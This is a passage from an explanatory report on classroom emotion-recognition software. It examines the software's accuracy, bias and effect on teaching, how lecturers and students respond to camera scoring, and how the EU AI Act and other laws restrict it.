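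There are few measurements on students. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found a modest effect of head coverings, and Sharma and colleagues attributed one student's low scores to glasses. GPT-4o's results on the test of eyes alone depended on race, which matters here because a camera sees little else of a masked face.

### Would more varied data and personal calibration fix this?

Developers can reply that these faults come from particular training sets, and that software would treat everyone alike if it were trained on more varied faces and compared each student's face with how it usually looks.

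Training the software on more varied faces should reduce errors caused by a lack of examples. Only 4 per cent of the training images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But Li and colleagues used FaceReader's separate model for East Asian faces on the Taiwanese photographs, so the 89.0 per cent already includes that remedy.

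Adding images from the internet can also add stereotypes. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an analysis of a huge public image collection, found men overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The associations were fairly weak. They were measured with emotion recognition models, which may be biased themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the imbalance is in the pictures.

Checking that a remedy has worked also takes a lot of data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between 70 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in another, researchers need about 350 confused students from each group. If one student in ten is confused at any time, they would have to record about 3,500 from each.

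Personal calibration works well for the students with a low brow in the first table. The software records each student's resting score and subtracts the excess 10 points, which raises its accuracy for them from 86 to 92 per cent. A one-sided mouth could be treated similarly. Calibration doesn't help with students who move their faces little, because their resting score was already 30. To learn that a rise of 10 points is large for them, the software would need recordings of each student when she is confused, with evidence that she was. Even then, a small movement is harder to tell from ordinary variation. With a threshold of 35 for these students, midway between their typical scores when confused and when not, the software would flag 14 of the 20 confused students but also 25 of the 80 others.

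Sümer and colleagues calibrated their classifier to each pupil by adding a labelled minute of that pupil's own video, but it still missed most of the low-engagement seconds.

Some errors would remain even with both remedies. A record of a student's resting face can't show whether she has lowered her brow in confusion or in concentration. Calibration can't help the software see a mouth covered by a veil. If a student always looks away to listen, the software can learn to ignore her gaze, but it then has less evidence about her than about other students.

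Calibration also requires the university to keep more data on each student. The software has to identify each student, which means adding face recognition to systems that don't identify students, such as the Kuwaiti one. It also has to store a record of how each face moves, which could reveal a medical condition, and update that record when a student grows a beard, changes her glasses or recovers from facial palsy.

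Collecting the labels would take the most work. If students reported their state every 40 seconds, as in PAFE, and were confused a tenth of the time, getting 20 reports of confusion from each student would take about 200 interruptions, or more than two hours of lectures. During those two hours, the lecturer would already know from the reports who was confused.

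## Do the readings help lecturers teach better?

Software can misread individual students and still give a lecturer an accurate picture of the class as a whole. If it flags one student who is following as confused and misses another who is lost, the share of confused students on the dashboard is still correct. This is the best argument for using the readings in a large hall. Cowen and colleagues gave it some support when they found that the faces of many viewers, averaged together, predicted the average feeling much better than a single face did. But the errors cancel out only if the software wrongly flags about as many students as it misses, which is often not the case in a lecture hall.

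### What a class average leaves in

Let p be the share of the class that is really confused. The software flags each confused student with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and each of the others with a probability of 1 minus its specificity. The dashboard therefore shows, on average,

shown rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the system has a sensitivity of 0.7 (it flags 70 per cent of confused students) and a specificity of 0.9 (it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others), which is generous. If 5 per cent of the class are confused, the dashboard shows 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13, or 13 per cent. If 20 per cent are confused, it shows 22 per cent. Both figures are too high, but a lecturer who knew the sensitivity and specificity could correct them by subtracting 10 percentage points and dividing by 0.6 (the sensitivity plus the specificity, minus 1).

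Now the lecturer dims the lights to show a diagram, and more students squint. Specificity falls to 0.8, and the dashboard shows 22.5 per cent of students as confused, although the true figure is still 5 per cent.

| Room | Really confused | Dashboard shows | After the bright-room correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Bright | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Dim | 5% | 22.5% | 21% |
| Dim | 20% | 30% | 33% |

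Averaging over more students reduces random error. In a class of 200 with 10 confused students, random misreadings would typically move the displayed confusion rate by about 2 percentage points, and in a class four times as large by half that. In a class of 20 with one confused student, they would move it by about 7 points, nearly as much as the 9-point difference in the displayed rate between classes with 5 and 20 per cent of students confused. Averaging doesn't reduce the error from dimming the lights, which adds 9.5 points in a class of any size because it affects every face at once.

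Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora (2025), in *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments*, tested software that reads students' faces through the cameras of their own devices. It was less precise in dim light, with a median precision of 0.75, compared with 0.88 in bright light.

Teaching can also cause shared errors, as when the whole class looks down to copy a proof. *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* (Guangming Daily 光明日报, 2026) cites a trial at one Chinese university in which software misjudged the head-up rate about 12 per cent of the time, mostly by taking students who were writing notes for inattentive ones. A hard slide makes students frown with concentration as well as confusion, so the software is more likely to flag students who are not confused just when the lecturer most wants to know who is lost.

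A defender of the dashboard could argue that lecturers should watch for changes in the readings and ignore their level. This works as long as the rate of false alarms stays constant, which it may well do during ten minutes of uninterrupted talking. If the rate changes because the lecturer has dimmed the lights, she at least knows that she dimmed them, while someone who sees only her average for the term does not.

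### Two reports of better results

One of the more striking claims that emotion readings improve students' work also concerns the system that Gutiérrez and colleagues tested. They studied it at a university in Ecuador, with 20 teachers and 150 technology students on partly online courses. The software analysed the students' faces, voices and writing in Moodle, a widely used platform for running courses. It sent students encouraging messages when it detected stress or anxiety, and gave teachers a summary for the class.

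Gutiérrez and colleagues compared records from a semester before the system was introduced with those from a semester after. The average engagement score, which counted forum activity, submitted assignments and requests for feedback, rose from 67.5 to 77.6 per cent, a relative increase of 15 per cent. The average final grade rose from 71.2 to 79.7, an increase of 12 per cent.

The study had no control group of students who went through the second semester without the system. If that semester's courses were easier or its students better prepared, the resulting gains would look like a benefit of the software. The researchers did not test whether the changes were larger than chance would produce, and they write that the results "do not establish a causal relationship". They still conclude that the system had a measurable impact on student outcomes.

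The 8.5-point rise in grades is also suspiciously large, given that grades in the first semester had a standard deviation of 7.4. If grades are normally distributed, the average student in the second semester did better than about 87 per cent of students in the first. A summary for teachers and some encouraging messages are unlikely to have caused a rise that large on their own.

Final grades are not an independent test either. Teachers said the stress readings helped them adjust workloads around the midterm examinations, and a lighter workload can raise grades without students learning more. Engagement could also have risen because of the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. The students had read how the system worked before agreeing to take part, so they knew that software was analysing their forum posts, and the engagement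 score counted those posts.

Even if the gains were real, they would be weak evidence for cameras. Gutiérrez and colleagues link motivation, stress, anxiety and frustration to participation and grades. According to their list, the software detects stress from the voice and the other three from text. It detects happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and contempt from faces, and they report no link between any of those and grades.

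The other claim comes from Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*. Their system for online classes at a Chinese university also combines images, sound and text. It alerts the instructor and sends students personal recommendations. They report a 9.97 per cent improvement in performance and about three times as much interaction between students over half an hour. The abstract does not define "performance" or mention a control group, random assignment or an independent test. Students also received recommendations, so a gain could come from those even if the emotion readings were useless.

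Some proponents claim benefits without presenting any data on outcomes. For example, Zhu and Juanatas (2025), in *Auxiliary Teaching and Student Evaluation Methods Based on Facial Expression Recognition*, propose filming medical students from several angles and giving teachers a record of each student's emotions. They say they have found that the technology can significantly enhance interaction between teachers and students, but they concede in their limitations section that its effect on teaching is uncertain.

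*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) shows that better evidence is possible, although it tested a different kind of tool. Learning improved, but the researchers could not detect any effect on engagement, measured by attendance, participation, homework or time spent online, depending on the class. The estimate was −0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.20, which is too wide to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Even so, engagement was a poor substitute for a test of learning, because a university that had judged the tool by engagement alone would have seen no reason to keep it.

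A similar trial of face readings would need to randomly assign classes to three groups. Lecturers in the first group would see real readings, those in the second would see readings recorded in another class, and those in the third would see none. People who did not know which group a student was in would then set and mark the test. The second group is important because a lecturer with a dashboard may look up more and slow down, whatever it shows.

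### Showing presenters their audience

One experiment came close to that design, though with online talks instead of lectures. *AffectiveSpotlight* (Murali, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for Microsoft Teams that scores each audience member's face. Furrowed brows and nods earn a high score, and neutral or sad faces a low one. Every 15 seconds the program shows the presenter the face with the highest score. It does not label the face, so the presenter interprets it herself, knowing what she has just said. The program therefore avoids interpreting expressions, which most lecture systems get wrong.

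Fourteen presenters each gave three short talks to audiences of about seven, on questions about the COVID-19 pandemic such as whether to wear masks. In one talk they saw a face chosen by the program, in another a face chosen at random, and in the third the ordinary Teams screen. The researchers varied the order and did not tell the presenters how the faces were chosen.

| Measure | Most expressive face | Random face | Ordinary Teams screen |
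|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of seeing the audience's reactions (1 to 7) | 5.87 | 4.71 | 5.00 |
| Ease of responding to them (1 to 7) | 5.53 | 4.36 | 4.43 |
| Average length of talk | 264 seconds | 202 seconds | 207 seconds |

The presenters were clearly more aware of their audience, and the random condition shows that this was not just the effect of having a face on the screen. Their opinions of how engaging and satisfying their talks were also came closer to the audience's. But neither the presenters nor the audience rated the talks as significantly better. The talks were about a minute longer, which Murali and colleagues connect with earlier findings that people are more willing to speak to a responsive audience. In a lecture of fixed length, spending longer on one topic leaves less time for others.

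The program also showed the presenter only 40 per cent of the audience over a talk, compared with 87 per cent when people were chosen at random, because the same few people kept producing the strongest expressions. One audience member complained that the presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny. A lecturer who relied on such a tool could end up teaching to the most expressive students, and would rarely see those who move their faces little.

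The study's conditions were easier for the software than those in a lecture. In a pilot, differences in lighting, backgrounds and camera angles had made the software less accurate, so Murali and colleagues asked everyone to sit facing the camera in good light with nothing covering their face. They asked the audience a few questions about the content to check that people were listening, but did not set out to measure learning.

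*How Presenters Perceive and React to Audience Flow Prediction In-situ* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier, smaller trial of a dashboard that does label the audience. Eight instructors gave live online lectures to 21 learners while the dashboard showed what percentage of them the software classed as bored, anxious or in "flow", a state of absorbed concentration. In some sessions, an alarm sounded when boredom or anxiety reached half the class. The instructors found the display useful, but the classifier had matched learners' own reports only 64 per cent of the time, with a kappa of .30. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the display works. Murali and colleagues add that Sun's team acknowledged an increase in the presenter's mental workload.

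*CalmResponses* describes a simpler approach that shows a speaker where the audience is looking and when people nod, without inferring emotion. Speakers used fewer filler words when they could see the audience's gaze, and rated themselves higher when they could see nodding. These results show benefits to the speaker, but not that the audience understood more.

*Sense the Classroom*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, describes a class-level display that teachers helped to design. They wanted to control what feedback they received and to avoid being overloaded. The software runs in each student's browser and sends the teacher only anonymous totals. The thesis found weak correlations between students' facial movements and the states they reported, and it leaves the effect on learning in live classes for future research. The display protects students' privacy better than most, but anonymous totals cannot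 give the teacher information that the individual readings lack.

### Asking the class

A lecturer can get a class-level figure much more cheaply by asking a multiple-choice question that students answer on their phones or by a show of hands. Some students will guess correctly, but the lecturer can roughly correct for this. With four options and students who guess evenly, a quarter of those who don't know the answer will get it right. So if 15 per cent of the class answer wrongly, the lecturer can divide by 0.75 to estimate that 20 per cent didn't know. Unlike the errors in facial readings, this correction doesn't change with the lighting.

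Chance also affects the question's results less than the software's. In a class of 200 where 40 students are lost, the corrected figure from the question would typically be off by about 2 percentage points by chance, if everyone answers and the students who follow get it right. With software that has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, it would be off by about 4 points, before counting any error shared across the whole room.

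A lecturer can learn more from a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question than from a frown. If most of the mistaken students pick the same option, she can see what they have misunderstood. She can also identify students who are confidently wrong and have no reason to look confused. Checking answers also avoids treating confusion itself as a fault, which matters because students who work their way out of confusion may learn more.

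Murali and colleagues describe several tools that collect responses directly from students. Mudslide lets people mark the points in an online lecture that confused them, and instructors found this more valuable and easier to interpret than comments left at the end. Chamillard found that students' participation through clickers, small handsets for answering questions in class, was strongly related to how much they learned. This doesn't show that clickers cause learning, since keen students probably answer more questions and learn more anyway.

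Asking students takes time. Murali and colleagues note that giving feedback can also distract both the audience and the presenter, and that very attentive people forget to do it. Sun and colleagues point out that bored students are easy to overlook because they don't take part. A lecturer who gets 120 answers from 200 students doesn't know how the other 80 are doing, and they may be the ones who are lost, but she can see that they didn't answer. A dashboard that averages only the faces it detects doesn't show how many students it left out.

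Students who are reluctant to raise a hand may still answer anonymously on a phone, which weakens the argument that cameras are needed for large or culturally diverse classes. Cameras do have the advantage of collecting readings continuously without interrupting anyone. A question every ten minutes can miss the sentence at minute 14 that confused half the class. The most sensible use of a live reading may therefore be to prompt the lecturer to ask a question, which wastes only a minute if the reading is wrong.

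Before buying a system, a university should compare it with a lecturer who asks students directly. Neither Murali's team nor Gutiérrez's made this comparison, so their results cannot show whether cameras add anything to a method that costs almost nothing.

### When the lecture has a score

The cases so far involve lecturers using the readings to try to improve their teaching. Lecturers behave differently when they think the readings may be used to judge them.

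Han Yanyan, the lecturer in southern China who kept telling her students to look up, told Sixth Tone that she used to open a new course with a joke. In September 2026 she arrived for her first class and found cameras around the room. Her university had mentioned a system that would measure head-up rates, participation and phone use, but she did not know what it would store or whether the data would count in her annual review. She dropped the joke and the chat she had planned about socialising, short dramas and using AI for homework. She kept closely to the textbook and weighed every sentence, because "I couldn't leave evidence of things I might not have done well." She felt that constantly reminding students to look up broke her flow.

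Her worry eased after some months, when she noticed that nobody had disciplined any of her colleagues over the data. She decided the system was "lots of thunder but little rain", though she still could not ignore the cameras. One lecturer's account can't show how common this is, and a nervous start with a new class has other causes. But her account shows how a system could make a lecture worse even if nobody uses its figures.

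A lecturer who wanted to raise her score might instead try to entertain her students. Lu Min, who teaches psychology in Henan, told China News Weekly that her students look up only when the conversation turns to friendship and dating, and lose interest when she gets to theory. If her head-up rate counted towards her appraisal, she would have a reason to cut the theory. Liu Han, the philosophy lecturer, estimates that the head-up rate in his own classes is about 10 per cent. He says this doesn't worry him, because the best-liked teacher of his student days had about the same rate.

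Lecturers were under pressure over head-up rates before the cameras arrived. At another university in Henan, teachers take turns inspecting one another's classes, according to Zhou Jin, an economics lecturer. If few heads are up, the college posts the figures in its staff chat group. Zhou says this is embarrassing but doesn't affect awards, though the university issues a formal criticism if its leaders notice the problem themselves. Teachers also worry that stricter discipline over phones will annoy students, who rate them at the end of term.

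Students can adapt to a score as well. Gao Ming, a researcher on higher education at Liaoning University, told Guangming Daily that teachers warn students to raise their heads when inspectors come, and that students raise them when the camera sweeps past. The head-raising rate then measures how well people respond to surveillance. Li Mingliang, a professor at Tianjin Foreign Studies University, calls this "performative" head-raising, in which the teacher designs some interaction, the students look up for it, and the managers get their data.

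These are experts' observations, not experiments, and the research on lecture software is of little help. Murali and colleagues did not tell their audience how the system worked, so that people would respond naturally. Students who know that a brow movement counts as confusion, or a raised head as attention, may behave differently from the people in such tests. Zhu and Juanatas concede that prolonged filming may make students resentful and less natural, which would distort the data their method needs. A researcher could test whether knowing what the software measures changes students' behaviour by filming every class in a course and telling only a randomly chosen half.

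He Tao reports that one university credits its system with raising attendance and attention, but the same problem applies here. Students may have come and looked up because they knew the university was counting. Higher attendance could still be good, but it would be an effect of enforcement, which a paper register might achieve as well.

### Private feedback and public scores

Accounts differ on how far universities use these figures to judge lecturers. Mao Li (毛莉, 2026) writes in the Science and Technology Daily commentary *建智慧教室要把“智慧”用对地方* that some universities tie them directly to students' grades and staff performance and hold lecturers to account for low rates. Students at Jiangnan and Southern Medical universities told Sixth Tone that staff had said the share of front-row seats in use and the amount of interaction were also being added to teachers' evaluations and could affect how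 their classes rank.

Researchers interviewed by Guangming Daily describe a more hesitant approach. Xu Gaoming, a professor at Changzhou University, says many universities have installed systems without rules on who may use the data and how, and most do not tie the data to pay or promotion. Gao says some universities weight attendance and head-up rates heavily and link them to the right to teach a course, and a few include them in staff assessment. Li has heard of attempts to link them to students' marks and teachers' awards, but says these are not yet in operation. The rule at Wuhan University's School of Urban Design remains the clearest documented case, and it grew out of in-person inspections.

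Comparing lecturers by their class averages requires stronger evidence than giving them private feedback does. Suppose two lecturers use the same software for a term. One teaches in a bright room, where 20 per cent of her students are confused at a typical moment. The other teaches in a dim room, where 5 per cent of his are. Their dashboards show 22 and 22.5 per cent, so a manager would conclude that the two teach equally well. Recording more lectures would make both figures steadier but would not make the comparison fairer.

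Chen (2025), in *Evaluation of teaching quality in accounting smart education classrooms*, proposes to judge teaching from students' expressions and argues that the software optimises teaching because it detects expressions consistently. But software can detect expressions consistently and still rank lecturers wrongly. Course difficulty also affects expressions, so a lecturer who teaches the hardest course in the department will see more frowns than a colleague who teaches an introduction.

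Liu Hong (刘虹, 2026), in *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？*, a commentary in the newspaper Wenhui Bao, rightly argues that using data to reach a verdict demands more than using it to find something worth looking into. A lecturer who sees a room of lowered heads knows what task she has just set, but a percentage alone leaves that out. Xu similarly thinks that the figures have some value for diagnosis but that the risks of using them in appraisal far outweigh the benefits.

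Automated feedback can improve teaching when it goes to the teacher and concerns something a machine can record directly. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) randomly assigned 1,030 tutors to receive either no feedback or feedback based on recordings of their own sessions. In some groups, learners received feedback too. Tutors who got feedback changed how they invited learners to think aloud, and the learners responded with more reasoning, but the balance of talk between tutors and learners did not change. In earlier randomised trials, instructors who received such feedback talked less or took up more of their students' ideas.

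This result favours classroom recording, but it does not carry over to reading emotions from faces. Software can transcribe a tutor's question with few errors, and the tutor can read the transcript and judge whether the feedback is fair. A lecturer can't check a reading that 13 per cent of her class were confused at 10.14. The feedback also measured the tutors' own speech, which they could change directly, whereas a lecturer can change her students' faces only indirectly.

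A promise alone doesn't keep readings private. Lin Ping, a lecturer in Anhui province, told Sixth Tone that her institution installed its system over the winter break and she learned of it only afterwards. The system also tracks whether teachers arrive on time. At first, any member of staff who logged in could see every instructor's records. After strong objections, the institution limited access to teachers and senior administrators. This protected lecturers from curious colleagues, but they could still be scored, because those administrators might use the records in appraisals.

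To get the benefits of private feedback, a university would have to keep individual lecturers' readings from managers and tell lecturers so before the first class. Han's university had disciplined nobody over the data by the end of the term, but she didn't know who would see the figures, so she taught as though her managers would.

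## Where is emotion recognition in classrooms banned or restricted?

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers students' emotions from their faces, voices or movements, even if only the lecturer sees the readings. Britain, China and the United States have no equivalent ban. They rely on data protection law or on rules about face recognition, which often don't cover software that reads expressions without identifying anyone.

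### What the EU ban covers

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the EU ban applies only when someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system to infer emotions in a workplace or education institution, for a purpose that is neither medical nor related to safety. A vendor and the university that buys from it can therefore each break the law.

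The Commission also limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data from faces, voices, posture, gestures and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. The ban would therefore cover the face and voice readings in the Ecuadorian system that Gutiérrez and colleagues tested, but not its analysis of what students write in Moodle.

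Blurring faces, as the Virginia Tech pipeline does, is unlikely to take a system outside the ban, because the Commission considers the ban to cover inferring emotions from posture or movement.

The Commission interprets "education institutions" to include public and private institutions at every level, online or in person, and their admissions tests. A student may choose to practise a language with an app that uses emotion recognition, but her university may not require her to use it. Lecturers have the same protection, because the lecture hall is their workplace.

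The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for organisations with a turnover above 500 million euros. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public university may face a much smaller penalty than the company that sold it the software.

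The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a study like that of Sümer and colleagues, who filmed German pupils, would probably still be possible, subject to data protection law. A university that used the same software in everyday teaching would lose the exemption.

### Weak science and unequal power

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace*, 2025). The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban that year, with exceptions for health and research. The legislators explain their reasons for the ban in Recital 44, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the Act and help courts interpret it.

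One reason for the ban is what Recital 44 calls the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading a feeling from a face. The other reason is the unequal power between employer and worker, or school and student, since a student who depends on a university for her degree is in a weak position to object to its cameras.

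Kupiec, a researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the ban would still be justified if the software improved, although some commentators fear otherwise. In his view, the ban rests mainly on power, and even an accurate system would turn students' feelings into something an institution can use against them.

The Act's treatment of other settings supports him. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy, but the ban does not stop it from using them to read its customers' emotions. The science is equally weak in both cases, and only the balance of power differs. Article 5(1)(f) also has no accuracy threshold, so a vendor could not avoid the ban by publishing better accuracy figures.

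### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. It accepts only certified medical devices for therapeutic uses. For example, a university may use emotion recognition to help an autistic student understand other people's feelings, but it may not monitor students for stress, burnout or depression. Kupiec adds that "medical" refers to the health care of the person concerned. Filming medical students to judge their engagement, as Zhu and Juanatas propose, would not qualify.

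Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The Commission's example is an employee who loses concentration while handling dangerous machines or chemicals. The same reasoning might cover a chemistry practical, but probably not a lecture. The university would also have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and it could not reuse the data for anything else.

Systems that qualify for an exception still count as high-risk under the Act, so they are lawful but subject to strict requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed those requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since August 2026, however, anyone using emotion recognition has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, according to the European Commission.

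The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. It requires personal data to be accurate enough for their purpose, and Kupiec thinks emotion readings can hardly meet this standard because nobody can check them against what the student felt.

### Where the boundary falls

Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion recognition. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions, gestures and movements, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion. The table applies these exclusions to a lecture or an examination.

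| What the software does | Position under Article 5(1)(f) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that a student is smiling | Outside the ban | Draws no conclusion about her feelings |
| Concludes that she is happy | Banned | Infers an emotion |
| Reports that she is drowsy | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Reports that she is bored | Banned | Boredom is an emotion in the Commission's examples |
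| Averages individual emotion readings for the whole class | Probably banned | Reads each person first |
| Tracks her gaze in an online exam to catch hidden notes | Outside the ban | Infers no emotion |
| Uses the same gaze data to report anxiety | Banned | Infers an emotion |
| Reports the share of raised heads | Disputed | Depends on whether it counts as a reading of attention |

Many products combine lawful and unlawful functions. Pabba and Kumar's six-state classifier could lawfully be used to report yawning or sleepiness, but not boredom or frustration.

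Relabelling boredom as tiredness would be an obvious way around the ban. The Commission warns against a similar move, calling an emotion an "attitude", but a regulator might struggle to prove that boredom had been relabelled. The Future of Privacy Forum's post on emotion recognition, from the same series, points out that pain and fatigue also change the face in ways people can mistake for emotion.

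Recital 18's eleven examples of emotions do not include confusion, the state a lecturer would most like to know about. A vendor would have a weak argument that confusion is a state of knowledge and not an emotion, because the list is open-ended, the Commission wants a broad reading, and psychologists who study learning routinely count confusion as an emotion.

### Is attention an emotion?

The European Commission's examples include an education institution that uses "an emotion recognition AI system" to infer students' interest and attention. This could mean that inferring attention is itself emotion recognition, or that the ban applies only when the software infers attention from an emotion.

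Official summaries describe the ban on attention monitoring in education differently. *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, written for EPALE, the European Commission's platform for adult educators, describes the banned practice as assessing attention and motivation through emotion recognition. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives an example that doesn't mention emotion recognition, a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers.

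Under the German wording, a head-up rate presented as a measure of attention would be unlawful. Under the other reading it might be lawful, because software that counts raised heads detects movement rather than feelings. The Commission leaves gaze tracking in exams and software that detects students talking to each other during an online lecture outside the ban, because neither infers an emotion.

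The narrower reading fits the text better, because Article 5(1)(f) refers only to emotions and psychologists distinguish attention from emotion. Further down the same page, the agency also lists inferring emotions as a condition of the ban, and it says it based its overview on the Commission's guidelines. Its example may therefore be shorthand rather than a deliberate extension of the ban.

But the broader reading fits the purpose better, because a university that scores students' attention has the same power over them as one that scores their moods. A cautious university would treat any attention score derived from faces or posture as banned. It might still publish a count of raised heads, but only if nobody used it as a measure of attention, and then it would have little reason to count them. Kupiec argues that what matters is how an institution relies on a system in practice, so relabelling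 the dashboard would not be enough.

### Groups, intentions and biometric data

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act concerns the emotions "of a natural person", meaning an individual human being. The Commission accepts that a system measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd does not infer any particular person's emotions. Developers of class-level dashboards might hope that the same reasoning covers their products.

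Most lecture systems that report a class average would still count as emotion recognition under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft gives the example of a system that judges the mood of a concert audience from people's voices, faces and movements. The Commission classifies it as emotion recognition because it screens individuals first, as most of these lecture systems do. Sending the teacher only anonymous totals, as the software in *Sense the Classroom* does, probably makes no difference, since the draft also counts a smartwatch that reports a mood only to its wearer. A microphone that measured only how noisy the hall was would not count.

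Sources disagree on whether the ban also covers inferring intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions. The Commission, the German agency and the Dutch data protection authority include them. Kupiec does too, and writes that the wording of the Article explicitly covers both, although the sentence he quotes from it mentions only emotions.

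The distinction between detecting behaviour and inferring intention matters most in online exams. Software that reports that a student's eyes left the screen has detected a movement. Kupiec would apply the ban if the software reported that she intends to cheat, because that is an inference about her intention. The Commission's 2026 draft classes software that detects cheating during tests as high-risk, which suggests that the Commission thinks software can detect cheating without inferring what the student intends.

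The definition of biometric data is also unsettled. Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that requirement, and the Commission relies on the omission. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under Recital 14, the Act's definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's.

Under the Commission's interpretation, a European university could not use a system like the Kuwaiti one, which classifies faces without identifying anybody. If the courts preferred the GDPR's definition of biometric data, the university could argue that the software never processed any, and the ban would not cover many of the products it seems intended to cover.

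Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle these questions, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, but none appears to have published a decision against a university as of early December 2026. The closest precedent dates from 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank over its use of software to analyse emotions in recorded calls and ordered it to stop. The authority relied on the GDPR and stressed the weak position of employees.

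The Digital Omnibus amended Article 5 of the AI Act in 2026 but kept the ban on inferring emotions. It added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### Britain, China and the United States

Britain has no specific ban, but its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a warning about emotion analysis in October 2022. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said that the technology might not work yet, or ever, and that the office had not seen any that met the requirements of data protection law. The office threatened to investigate organisations that used it irresponsibly. A British university could therefore install a system, but it would have to justify it to the regulator under data protection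 law.

China's rules focus on identifying people. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric information as sensitive, so an organisation needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and the person's separate consent to use it. Rules on face recognition that took effect in June 2025 also prohibit making it the only way to verify identity when another method would work. A university that takes attendance by face should therefore offer an alternative, such as a student card.

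But the 2025 rules define face recognition as technology that identifies individuals, so they do not cover software that counts raised heads or labels expressions without identifying anyone. The general law still protects recordings of identifiable students. Nanjing University's statement that it does not perform face recognition without authorisation therefore concerned the more heavily regulated function. In 2019, after another university in Nanjing tried face recognition in classrooms, a Ministry of Education official said that the ministry would restrict the practice and urged institutions to collect as little student data as possible.

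European regulators have also objected under the GDPR to using facial recognition to take attendance. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor for testing it on 22 pupils. The pupils had consented, but the authority found that their consent was not freely given because they depended on the school.

In the United States, the closest state rules also concern identifying people, and some don't cover universities. New York banned face recognition in schools in 2023, but not in higher education. Illinois requires private organisations to get written consent before scanning face geometry, but its law exempts public bodies and financial institutions. Federal judges have dismissed claims against private universities, including DePaul and Northwestern, because their role in student lending makes them financial institutions.

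Colorado's 2022 law requires public bodies, including state universities and colleges, to give notice before they adopt a face recognition service and to publish a report on how they will use it. The law covers services that identify, verify or persistently track people. It would apply to a state university's use of software that recognised students at the door, but probably not to software that rated their boredom anonymously.

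### Microsoft's withdrawal

Companies can also restrict the technology by refusing to sell it. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, one of the two that Rhue had tested for racial bias. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

Microsoft gave reasons close to those in Recital 44, two years before the AI Act became law. The company said that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling did not hold across uses, regions and groups of people. It also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use the results to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. Microsoft also removed estimates of age, gender and smiling, which went further than the EU's ban, since the ban permits software to note a smile. It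 kept the technology available for accessibility, such as in an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

The withdrawal showed that a large vendor doubted the technology despite having a commercial interest in it. It has less practical effect now, because a university no longer needs a dedicated emotion service. Dong and colleagues, for example, asked Gemini, a general-purpose model, to look for confusion in videos of students. The EU ban covers the use of any AI system to infer students' emotions, including general-purpose models.
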